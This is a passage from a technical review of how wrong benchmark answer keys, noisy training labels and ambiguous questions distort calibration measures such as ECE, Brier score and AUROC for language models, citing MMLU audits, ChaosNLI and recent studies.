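| 80% | 75.2% | 4.8 points | 21% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 6.1 points | 56% |
| 100% | 93.5% | 6.5 points | 100% |

The distortion grows with accuracy because a better model gives more correct answers that a wrong key can mark as errors, and fewer wrong answers that could match a wrong key by luck. Wrong keys don't change the average score of a model that guesses at random. The largest GPT-3 model answered about 44% of MMLU correctly in 2020, so wrong keys could add little to its calibration error. For a model that answers 95% correctly, more than half of the recorded errors come from mistakes in the key.

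The formula also applies within each confidence group. On a reliability diagram, the points for a calibrated model fall on a straight line from (0.25, 0.25) to (1, 0.935) instead of on the diagonal. Answers given with 99% confidence would have a measured error rate of 7.4% instead of 1%. With four options, the model's chosen answer always has a probability of at least 25%, so no group lies above the diagonal and the gaps can't cancel out. The ECE of the 95% accurate model is therefore 0.061.

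When a model is accurate, the number of answer options has little effect on false overconfidence. At 95% accuracy, false overconfidence is 5.9 points with two options and about 6.2 points for free-form answers, where a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that label errors generally bias the estimated ECE and that adding questions doesn't remove the bias. With all 14,042 MMLU test questions, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 89% is only about 0.3 points, so the result would be precise but still six points too low. Majority voting among annotators only partly fixes the problem. If three annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of the questions, the majority is still wrong on 2.8%. Voting also doesn't correct a misconception that all three share.

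### Underconfidence that looks like calibration

Wrong keys can also make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. A model that is always right but reports 93.5% confidence on every question is underconfident by 6.5 points. If 6.5% of the keys are wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 93.5%, so its measured ECE is zero.

Suppose two models always answer correctly, but the first reports 93.5% confidence and the second reports 99.5%. The second is better calibrated, with a true expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 against 0.065. If the answer key wrongly marks 6.5% of each model's answers as incorrect, the second model's measured ECE is 0.060 and the first's is zero, so the worse-calibrated model gets the better score.

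The Brier score has the same problem. It is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards a model for reporting the chance of matching the key. Here that chance is 93.5%, so the first model gets the better Brier score, 0.061 against 0.064. With a correct key, the scores would be about 0.004 and 0.00003, and the second model would score better.

### Mistakes that do not fall at random

Real mistakes in a key have causes, such as a misleading textbook formula or an outdated source, so they are unlikely to fall evenly. A more general formula makes no assumption about where they fall. For a calibrated model, the false overconfidence is

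(share of answers that are right but marked wrong) − (share that are wrong but marked right)

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on four-option questions and 6.5% of the keys are wrong. If the wrong keys are spread randomly, they add 4.8 points of apparent overconfidence. If they all fall on questions the model answers correctly, they add 6.5 points. If they all fall on questions the model gets wrong, and one in three of its answers to those questions matches the key by luck, they add 2.2 points of apparent underconfidence. If all of its answers to those questions match the wrong key, they add 6.5 points of apparent underconfidence. The effect cannot exceed the key-error rate in either direction.

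A model can make the same mistake as the key because it has learned the same misconception, as could happen on the MMLU question about imports. It can also learn the wrong answer directly, since benchmark questions and their answers circulate online and end up in training data. A model might memorize the key to a 1,000-question benchmark, including 65 wrong answers, and repeat it with 100% confidence. Its measured accuracy would be 100% and its measured ECE zero, although it would be wrong on 65 questions and overconfident by 6.5 percentage points. A model that answered all 1,000 questions correctly with 100% confidence would have a measured ECE of 0.065, although its true ECE would be zero.

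Memorization of benchmark questions seems to be common. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six frontier models on 513 MMLU questions each by hiding part of each question and asking the model to fill it in. On average, the test flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorized. However, a model can remember a question without repeating its key. All twelve models in the comparison described earlier rejected the key on the imports question, so wrong keys do not always override what a model has learned elsewhere. How often they do is uncertain, and the rate affects measured accuracy. If a model repeated half of the wrong keys and answered everything else correctly, its measured accuracy would equal its true accuracy by coincidence.

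### Ranking and automatic graders

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and wrong keys distort it too. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out the effect for an automatic grader that makes mistakes, and the same mathematics applies to a faulty key. Let r be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and w the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to confidence among right answers and among wrong answers, their result simplifies to

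measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(r + w − 1)

Random marking errors pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5, the value for chance. For the 95% accurate model with 6.5% wrong keys, 99.9% of the answers marked right are correct (r = 0.999), but only 44% of those marked wrong are incorrect (w = 0.44). A true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.68 for this model and as 0.87 for a model with 40% accuracy.

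When researchers compare several ways of measuring confidence on the same answers, r and w are the same for every method, so random errors in the answer key do not change the methods' ranking on average. These errors can change the ranking of different models, because r and w change with accuracy. A better model could therefore appear worse at recognizing its own mistakes.

The order is no longer reliable if the grader's mistakes are correlated with the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length can create this correlation. When the confidence score is the product of token probabilities, it is lower for longer answers, and some graders that count overlapping words also penalize long answers, even correct ones. These graders then mark long answers wrong when the model's confidence is also low, which makes the confidence score seem to predict errors better than it does.

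The study tested eight confidence measures with seven graders on four datasets and four models, and the ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Using answer length as a sign of uncertainty was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. People also checked 450 of the answers, with four annotators for each, and the language-model judges agreed with them more closely than the other graders did.

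If the same language model supplies the confidence and judges the answers, it may assign high confidence to a false answer and then mark it correct for the same reason. Santilli and colleagues note that this could inflate the results, although they expect the effect to be limited because the judge makes few mistakes.

### Wrong labels in grading, training and fitting

The wrong labels discussed so far affect only the grading, not the model. Wrong labels in training data change the model itself, and wrong labels in the data used to fit a correction change how the model's confidence is adjusted. In both cases the model can really become miscalibrated, usually by being underconfident.

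Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, compared how errors in test labels and training labels affect fairness audits, which check whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. They used classifiers for tasks such as predicting income and treated the original labels as correct. In one experiment, they kept each model fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels. Flipping 10% of the labels on the income task changed the calibration error by at least 20% of its original value. In every dataset, the change was larger for the smallest demographic group than for the largest.

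In the other experiment, they flipped only the training labels. Flipping even 5% of them could noticeably change the results for the smallest groups. Training methods designed to tolerate label errors did not fully solve the problem. In a test on modified photographs, these methods protected the larger group as long as fewer than about 25% of the labels were wrong, but the smaller group's calibration suffered even at low error rates.

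Part of the effect on small groups is probably chance, since a few flipped labels can change a small group's accuracy a lot. The same should be true of subjects within a benchmark. MMLU's 57 subjects average about 250 test questions each, so calibration results for single subjects are less reliable than the overall result.

#### Training on wrong labels

Training on wrong labels tends to lower a model's confidence. If 20% of the labels for a certain kind of question are wrong at random, the model gets the lowest training loss by giving about 80% probability to the correct answer, even when the question is unambiguous. Nixon and colleagues observed this in image classifiers, which became less confident as the share of wrong training labels increased. The model's 80% confidence would look calibrated on a test with the same share of wrong labels, but underconfident on a test with correct labels.

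Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the effect of wrong training labels on a small language model called Laya. Laya reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support request, and gives a probability for every option without writing any text. They trained it on 2,818 examples written and labelled by another language model, after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. The 1,065 test examples kept their original labels.

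| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, the model went from overconfident to clearly underconfident. Accuracy barely changed and the ECE fell slightly, so the shift would not have been visible from those two metrics alone.

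In the last run, each wrong label was the option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one. These errors reduced accuracy more than the same number of random errors did, but average confidence was about the same, at 72% compared with 71%. The likely reason is that the wrong labels followed a consistent pattern, which the model could learn. The answers it learned from them were marked wrong because the test labels were correct, but they would have gained marks if the test key had contained the same mistakes.

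The study doesn't show how much of the underconfidence came from training itself, because Laya's training program also fits temperatures on a held-out tenth of the examples, which contained the same share of wrong labels. Each noise level was run only once. The test labels are also imperfect, since a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of them. But errors at that rate could shift the gap by at most 3.5 points, far less than the change Khan and Misri found.

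#### Fitting a correction to wrong labels

Penso isolated the effect of fitting the temperature to wrong labels by training image classifiers on the original labels and corrupting only the labels used for temperature scaling. The fitted temperature was too high and rose roughly in line with the share of wrong labels. The table shows the ECE on correctly labelled test images for a 50-layer network. The last column uses the key-error formula to calculate how underconfident the network would be if its confidence exactly matched the wrong labels.

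| Images | No correction | Fitted to correct labels | Fitted to 20% wrong labels | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5% | 1.4% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Skin lesions | 1.7% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12.9% | 16.8% |

In all three cases the network would have been better calibrated without the correction. The formula predicts the damage fairly well for the chest X-rays and skin lesions but overestimates it for colon tissue, perhaps because a single temperature can't match the wrong labels at every level of confidence.

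Fitting to imperfect labels can still help if the original miscalibration is large. In another of Penso's experiments, 5% of the labels were wrong in both training and fitting. Temperature scaling still cut the ECE from 25.5% to 4.9% on a balanced set of chest X-rays, but raised it from 1.5% to 4.1% on the skin lesions. Methods designed for noisy labels can tolerate more errors. *LWCal* (2026) presents a method for tabular data classifiers that improved calibration when 10% to 30% of the labels were wrong. At 40%, the uncorrected classifier had the lowest log loss.

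These results matter for language models because temperature scaling is often fitted and tested on different questions from the same benchmark. If 6.5% of the keys are wrong in both sets of questions, an accurate model's fitted confidence will be about six points too low, but the measured calibration error will be almost zero.

#### Thresholds set with wrong labels

Some systems use labelled data to decide which statements to show. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) describes one for models that answer questions about images. The system splits each response into separate claims, asks the model how likely each one is to be true, and removes every claim that scores below a threshold. It sets the threshold using 400 labelled examples, so that the share of false claims stays within a chosen limit.

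Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, recalculated the confidence threshold for showing a claim, and tested the result against the original labels. With no flipped labels, the system removed every claim from 25% of the responses, which amounts to not answering. This rose to 53.5% with 5% of the labels flipped, 67.8% with 10% and 77.1% with 15%, because the flipped labels made the model's claims look less reliable and so raised the threshold.

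The average share of false claims fell from 5.4% to less than 0.1%, partly because an empty response counts as having no false claims. Random errors therefore made the system safer but much less useful. If annotators instead tended to overlook false claims, the threshold would be too low, and the system could show more false claims than its limit allows.

### When a few wrong keys can be ignored

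One objection is that a few per cent of wrong keys cannot matter much. Most of the experiments above flipped between 5% and 40% of the labels at random, and a carefully checked benchmark may have fewer errors. With 1% wrong keys, a calibrated model with 95% accuracy would look overconfident by only 0.9 percentage points.

The objection also holds when the measured gap is far larger than the key-error rate. It holds for models with low accuracy too, as long as the mistakes in the answer key are roughly random. Random key mistakes also can't explain why models are more overconfident on hard questions, because such mistakes create more false overconfidence on easy ones. Wrong keys could produce that pattern only if they were much more common among the hard questions.

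The objection fails for accurate models with small gaps. If a model is 95% accurate and appears overconfident by seven points, 6.5% wrong keys could account for nearly all of the gap. The same share of wrong keys can also create a false trend. If a series of perfectly calibrated models rose from 40% to 95% accuracy on a benchmark, their measured ECE would climb from 0.013 to 0.061, and researchers might conclude that newer models are worse at judging their own answers.

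## The case that a question without one right answer has no calibration target

Some questions have no single right answer, because their wording is ambiguous or because careful people disagree about them. A wrong answer key can be corrected when a right answer exists, but for these questions a new key would only replace one debatable answer with another. "The probability that the answer is correct" may then not refer to anything. Researchers first made this argument about classification tasks in which many people label the same item, and later extended it to language models' free-form answers.

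### A classifier that copies human judgement

Baan and colleagues start from the premise that any measure of calibration should count a classifier as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match the distribution of human judgements. For example, if 70% of people would choose one label for an item and 30% another, a classifier that reports exactly 0.70 and 0.30 meets this condition.

When the answer key is a majority vote, the ECE penalizes even a classifier that reproduces the annotators' split exactly. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on each of 100 items. The ideal classifier gives the majority label 70% confidence and always picks it, so its accuracy against the key is 100% and its ECE is 0.30. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to report 100% confidence in labels that 30% of annotators reject.

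Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The dataset's creators chose items on which no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. The new annotators still agreed on some items. For example, when the premise described a young girl playing with a Slinky, all 100 chose neutral on whether she was five years old. On other items they split almost evenly. When an elderly woman was crafting a design on a loom, 35 accepted that she was sewing, 34 rejected it and 31 chose neutral.

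The test compared three sets of predictions on about 1,500 items. The first came from RoBERTa, a language model trained here as a classifier, and the second came from the same model after temperature scaling. The third came from an ideal classifier, which gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the item's 100 labels.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
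| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Items with the labels ranked as people rank them | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average distance from the annotator distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The ideal classifier has the worst ECE of the three. Since its accuracy is 1, its ECE of 0.25 means the majority label had an average share of 75%. The dataset's creators looked for disagreement, so the penalty would be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

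The last three rows of the table are the measures that Baan and colleagues propose instead. All three compare a prediction with the annotator distribution for the same item, so they can be computed without confidence groups. Suppose a model gives the sewing statement a probability of 0.90 for entailment, 0.06 for contradiction and 0.04 for neutral. It ranks the labels in the same order as the annotators. Its entropy is 0.39 and theirs is 1.10, so the entropy error is −0.71, which means the model is far too decisive. (The table averages the absolute values of these errors.) The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, or 0.55.

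Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four-fifths but reduced the average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items, which gives the method its best possible result. Scaling left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer with almost no error. On average, the model went from more decisive than the annotators to less decisive.

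An ideal classifier copies the labels used to score it, which gives it an unfair advantage in this comparison. Baan and colleagues therefore built two more realistic versions, each from a random 20 of the 100 labels for every item. The errors of these two versions had nearly the same distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.004. The divergence between RoBERTa's errors and those of the first version was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. A model can evidently have a low ECE even when its probabilities differ greatly from the spread of human opinion.

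### Majority votes and individual judgements

The result depends on taking the key from the majority vote. If the key instead held the label of one randomly chosen annotator per item, the ideal classifier in the 70-to-30 example would match it about 70% of the time, and its ECE would be close to zero. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration this way, calculating ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotator distribution and averaging the result over 100 draws.

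The two versions of the ECE can move in opposite directions. Tao and colleagues made an artificial dataset with two clear groups of points and one group on which annotators split 70 to 30. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised the model's confidence even on points where annotators disagreed. Fitting to the annotator distribution avoids this.

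A question can still have a calibration target when people disagree about the answer, but the evaluator has to choose whether the model should predict the majority's answer or an individual's. Many language-model benchmarks have answer keys written by one author, and on a disputed question such a key is closer to one person's label than to a majority vote. A model whose confidence matched the spread of human opinion would therefore not necessarily look underconfident on these benchmarks.

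*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared three small models on decisions from educational assessment and found that their ECE was higher when annotators disagreed. Claude Haiku's ECE was 0.051 when the annotators were unanimous and 0.209 when they split two to one. Gemini Lite's rose from 0.066 to 0.374 and GPT Nano's from 0.094 to 0.180. The study suggests that the models' uncertainty on split decisions was at least partly appropriate. But the comparison can't separate this explanation from the possibilities that split decisions are harder and that the models didn't lower their confidence enough.

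A split vote also doesn't always mean that several answers are reasonable. People weave on a loom, so some of the 35 annotators who accepted "sewing" may have been wrong. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that real disagreement is hard to tell from noise, although ChaosNLI had strict quality control. The problem is worse on factual benchmarks. If half of a group of economics students made the textbook mistake on the MMLU question about imports, a model that matched their distribution of answers would assign 50% probability to a false statement. The annotator distribution is a sensible target for questions of interpretation, but not for questions of fact.

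### When varied answers stop being a sign of error

Many ways of measuring a language model's confidence assume that the model is unsure when it gives different answers to the same question. Tomov and colleagues prove that this works when a question has one right answer and explain why it can fail when there are several. They want to estimate epistemic uncertainty, KL(p\* ‖ p), which measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution p\*.

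If only one answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to that answer. When the model spreads its probability widely, the right answer cannot have a high probability. With two possible answers, for example, an entropy of 0.611 or more means that neither has a probability above 0.70, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.70, or about 0.36.

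Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee because a model can be confidently wrong. An entropy below 0.198 means that the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the model's loss is at least −log 0.05, or about 3.0, so a model with a low average loss can't make many such mistakes. For example, if its average loss is 0.2 and it is this confident on 80% of questions, at most 0.2 / (0.8 × 3.0), or about 8%, of those answers can be wrong.

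Neither guarantee holds when several answers may be right. On the *Frozen* question, a model that gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 has no epistemic uncertainty if those are the true probabilities of the answers. If Anna were the only right answer, its epistemic uncertainty would be −log 0.33, or 1.11. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation from those probabilities alone can distinguish them.

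The general proof works the same way for any prediction over K answers. The true distribution might equal the prediction, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. Or it might put all its probability on the answer the model gives the lowest probability, which makes the epistemic uncertainty at least log K. Comparing several models does not solve the problem. Even if three models each give a different answer with certainty, their average is exactly right when the three answers are equally likely.

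This proof is about what could be true of a single prediction, so varied answers might still be a useful warning on average. It also doesn't rule out using other information about the question. Tomov and colleagues point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. If every question were known to have several equally likely answers, varied answers would be a good sign and repeated ones a bad sign.

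### Tests on questions with several answers

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from two datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded them to ask for a single answer. They then counted how often English Wikipedia connects each accepted answer with the subject of the question, using a language model to check that a passage states the fact. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer each.

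The scores below show how often each method correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where chance would give 0.50. The first three rows are for Gemma 3 12B, and the last combines it with a Llama and a Qwen model.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
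| Small neural network reading the model's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all six models, the entropy method scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA but only between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, some methods did worse than chance. Larger models did not help, and the entropy method scored 0.69 on MAQA\* with the smallest Gemma model and 0.52 with the largest. Tomov and colleagues think this is because a small model often knows none of the answers, so its varied guesses do show ignorance.

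These results are limited evidence about how well the methods detect false answers. The true distribution in this experiment is a count of how often facts appear in text, and a model can be right without matching it. A model that always answers "Elsa" when asked for one princess has a large epistemic uncertainty by this measure, even though its answer is correct. The low scores show that the methods miss departures from the text frequencies, which is different from missing false answers.

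*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) counted any valid answer as correct. Each of its 12,000 questions has one, two, four or six right answers, and experts checked the underlying facts and added missing ones. A typical question asks for one person who received an award between two given years, so a wider range of years allows more answers.

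As the number of right answers per question rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while agreement among its sampled answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. If agreement is taken as confidence, the model went from 3 points overconfident to 26 points underconfident. The effect was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter version, whose agreement fell by 5.6 points rather than 15.4. The larger model has learned more of the valid answers, and its samples alternate between them.

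Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. A model might give a valid answer 18 times out of 20 but split those answers between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, so that neither appears often enough to look reliable. One alternative is to ask the model whether its answer is true. The resulting confidence was too high throughout, but it barely changed with the number of right answers a question had, falling from 79.3% to 75.5%. Wang and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers. On the full mixture of questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement among the sampled answers.

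A question with several valid answers therefore does have a calibration target, which is the chance that the given answer is on the complete list of valid ones. Agreement instead measures the chance of repeating an answer.

### The same question in three versions

Questions with several answers usually also differ from single-answer questions in topic and difficulty. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) controls for this by using three versions of each question. The first has a single right answer, the second accepts any of several answers, and the third leaves out something essential. For example, the first version might name three European football tournaments and ask which club was the first to win all three, while the third would refer only to "those tournaments". GPT-5 drafted the questions and people checked or rewrote them, which left 539 sets of three.

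The study tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models. It scored each method by discarding the least certain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives the average over the five models for four of the methods.

| Method | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, plus ambiguous versions | All three versions |
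|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (similarity to other sampled answers) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Entropy of answers grouped by meaning | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when questions had several valid answers or were ambiguous, but for opposite reasons. Uncertainty scores were too high when there were several valid answers. For example, if a model divides its probability equally among four valid answers, each gets 0.25, and a correct answer looks like a guess. Scores were too low on ambiguous questions because the models usually settled on one interpretation and kept giving the same answer. They appeared more certain than when they answered an ordinary question wrongly.

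However, four methods did slightly better on questions with several valid answers for Llama 3.1 8B, and seven did for Qwen 2.5 14B, possibly because smaller models know only one of the answers and repeat it. Newer models showed the same general decline. For GPT-5.4, the best method scored 0.745 on single-answer questions and 0.392 on those with several valid answers. The score for its stated confidence fell less, from 0.625 to 0.475.

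The finding about ambiguous questions partly reflects how Goloburda and colleagues graded them. They accepted only a request for clarification or a refusal, so even a definite answer that matched the intended meaning counted as wrong. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions, but the prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, which discourages asking. Under a rule that accepted any reasonable interpretation, many of the same confident answers would have counted as right.

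The answer lists may also be incomplete. A question should be easier when it has several valid answers, and the three smaller models did better on that version. But GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 88.5% to 84.6%. These larger models may have given valid answers missing from the lists, since annotators were asked only to check the listed answers, not to look for others. The same two models had the largest drops in score on questions with several answers, and missing answers could explain some of that decline.

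### Four meanings of a correct answer

People disagree about how to grade an ambiguous question because "correct" can refer to several different events. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when the series *The Office* ended. The American version ended in 2013 and the British one in 2003.

Suppose a model answers "2013" and is 98% sure this is right for the American series. Suppose also that 80% of the people who ask the question mean the American series, but only 60% of a benchmark's question writers do. The confidence the model should report depends on which event it is predicting.

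| Event | What decides it | Appropriate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer matches the key | Which series the question writer meant | 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.59 |
| The answer satisfies a randomly chosen asker | Which series that person meant | 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.78 |
| The answer is valid on some interpretation | Whether either series ended in 2013 | 0.98 |
| The question has one definite answer | Whether the wording identifies the series | Close to 0 |

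If a benchmark contained many questions like this one, a model that always reported 0.59 would have an ECE of zero. A model that reported 0.78 would look overconfident by about 20 points, although its confidence would be exactly right for the people who ask. One that reported 0.98 would look overconfident by 39 points, and one that reported zero because the question has no definite answer would look underconfident by 59 points. All four models could contain the same information about television and differ only in what their reported confidence measures.

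When a question is clear and has one right answer and a correct key, an answer that matches the key is also valid and satisfies the asker. On the *Frozen* question, either princess satisfies the asker, so only the chance of matching a one-answer key is lower. On the imports question, the correct answer is valid and should satisfy anyone who wants the truth, but it does not match the key. A better key would remove the conflict in both cases.

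Ambiguous wording is harmless if every interpretation leads to the same answer. Nahum and colleagues mention the world's tallest building, which can be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Ambiguity is a serious problem in a question like the one about *The Office*, where different people need different answers and the wording doesn't indicate which, so no single-answer key can be right for all of them.

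### Whether calibration is ill-defined

Baan and colleagues claimed that the ECE does not apply to data on which annotators disagree. Tao and colleagues describe them as having shown that the ECE is "theoretically ill-defined" on such data, which is a slightly different claim. The calculation itself, which gave the ideal classifier on ChaosNLI an ECE of 0.25, is well defined. For any set of answers and any key, the share of answers that match the key at each level of confidence is a definite number.

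The step from that share to the probability of being correct may be undefined. No fact makes "2013" correct and "2003" incorrect until someone says which series they mean, so the word "correct" in the usual definition of calibration has no fixed meaning for this question. Replacing it with "matches the key" makes the definition meaningful again, but calibration then measures how well the model predicts the answers chosen by the people who wrote the benchmark.

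Adding a few words would often give such a question a single right answer. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the example of a request for the covariance of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 5. Covariance measures how two sets of numbers vary together, and it has two standard formulas. The formula for a sample gives 1.67 and the one for a whole population gives 1.25. Including the word "sample" or "population" in the question would specify which formula to use.

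Ill-posed questions have a limited effect on the ECE of a benchmark made up mostly of clear ones. As with wrong keys, the effect can be no larger than the share of affected questions. If 5% of the questions are ill-posed, the way they are graded can change the ECE by at most 0.05. The argument matters most for datasets such as ChaosNLI, which deliberately includes questions that annotators disagree on.

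Removing the ill-posed questions would make the measurement cleaner, but people also ask ambiguous questions in ordinary life. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite AmbigQA's finding that more than half of natural queries are ambiguous. One example is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where the answer could be an anagram or dyslexia. A model could ask what the person meant, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely do so even when they recognize the ambiguity. The person then gets an answer and needs to know how far to rely on it.

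The chance that an answer satisfies a randomly chosen asker can serve as a calibration target. It is as well defined as a chance of rain, provided that someone specifies who is asking. Tao and colleagues defend their version of the ECE on similar grounds, as a measure of the overconfidence a user would experience.

Current uncertainty scores are a poor substitute. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that they predict errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Their error predictor scored better when it was also given an ambiguity label, in some cases by more than 10 points on the same measure that Goloburda and colleagues used. This is consistent with the proof by Tomov and colleagues, because an annotator's label adds information that the model's answer probabilities do not contain. But Staliūnaitė and colleagues accepted an answer that matched any of the reference answers,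 so their results are more about whether an answer is valid under some interpretation than whether it satisfies a particular person.

To estimate the chance of satisfying an asker, a model also needs the likelihood of each interpretation. Nahum and colleagues have a language model list the interpretations and, in one version of their method, estimate these likelihoods. For instance, a question about the face on the ten-dollar bill is more likely to concern US currency than Canadian or Australian. They tested the method only on detecting ambiguous questions, where its average AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that also generate answers. The likelihoods have not been tested against what people actually mean.

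They would also have to match the right people. If only 10% of British askers mean the American version of *The Office*, the appropriate confidence in "2013" is about 0.10 for them, compared with 0.78 for the wider group. Baan and colleagues accept that no single annotator distribution represents everyone. A benchmark with one answer per question doesn't record who might ask the question or how often they would intend each meaning. An appropriate confidence for those users can therefore exist even though the benchmark can't be used to check it.

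A single number may not be enough for the user either. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that an even spread of probability can mean that all the answers are plausible or that the model's prediction is unreliable. They recommend representing the two kinds of uncertainty separately. If a model is 50% confident in "2013" because it does not know which series the user means, the user can name the series. If it is 50% confident because it does not know when the American series ended, the user should look up the date.

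## How many items are flawed, and where the flaws gather

The three views disagree first about whether flawed items are rare and randomly distributed. If they are, wrong keys can create only a few points of calibration error on any benchmark. If flaws are common, or concentrated among the questions that models fail, they could explain much more of some of the best-known results.

### Audits of older benchmarks

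Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller published the first large audit in 2021, covering the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged items for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and crowd workers then checked them. About half of the flagged items were mislabelled, which put the average error rate across the test sets at 3.3% or more. The rate for ImageNet's validation images was at least 6%.

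These figures are minimums because nobody checked the items that the algorithm passed. People have since relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet images from scratch. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Haolin Guo, 2026), a study of vision benchmarks, reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by that count.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* used a random sample instead. Fourteen experts examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and looked up the original source where they could find it. For each question they asked whether the wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. More than 9% of the sample failed on one of these points. But the sample gives every subject equal weight, while MMLU has 1,534 test questions on professional law and only 166 on virology. Weighting each subject's rate r_s by its number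 of questions N_s gives

estimated rate = Σ (N_s / N) × r_s = 6.49%

The 6.5% figure includes flawed items of every kind, so the key-error rate ε must be lower. The earlier calculations, which assumed 6.5% wrong keys, therefore overstate the effect of wrong keys alone on an average MMLU score.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* describes the errors as random, meaning that their causes are hard to trace, but they are not spread evenly. The experts found flaws in 57% of the virology questions they examined and in more than 20% of those on logical fallacies and college chemistry. Questions copied from the same source tend to share its faults, or those of the program that copied them. In college chemistry, the program split some questions that ran over several lines, turning part of the question into option A and dropping option D. The answer key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct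 and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

When a subject has this many flawed questions, they can account for most of a good model's recorded errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the key on 60% of the 100 virology questions, but on 91% of those without flaws. It therefore disagreed with the key on about 4 of the 43 sound questions and about 36 of the 57 flawed ones. A calibration error measured on virology alone would be of very little use for judging the model.

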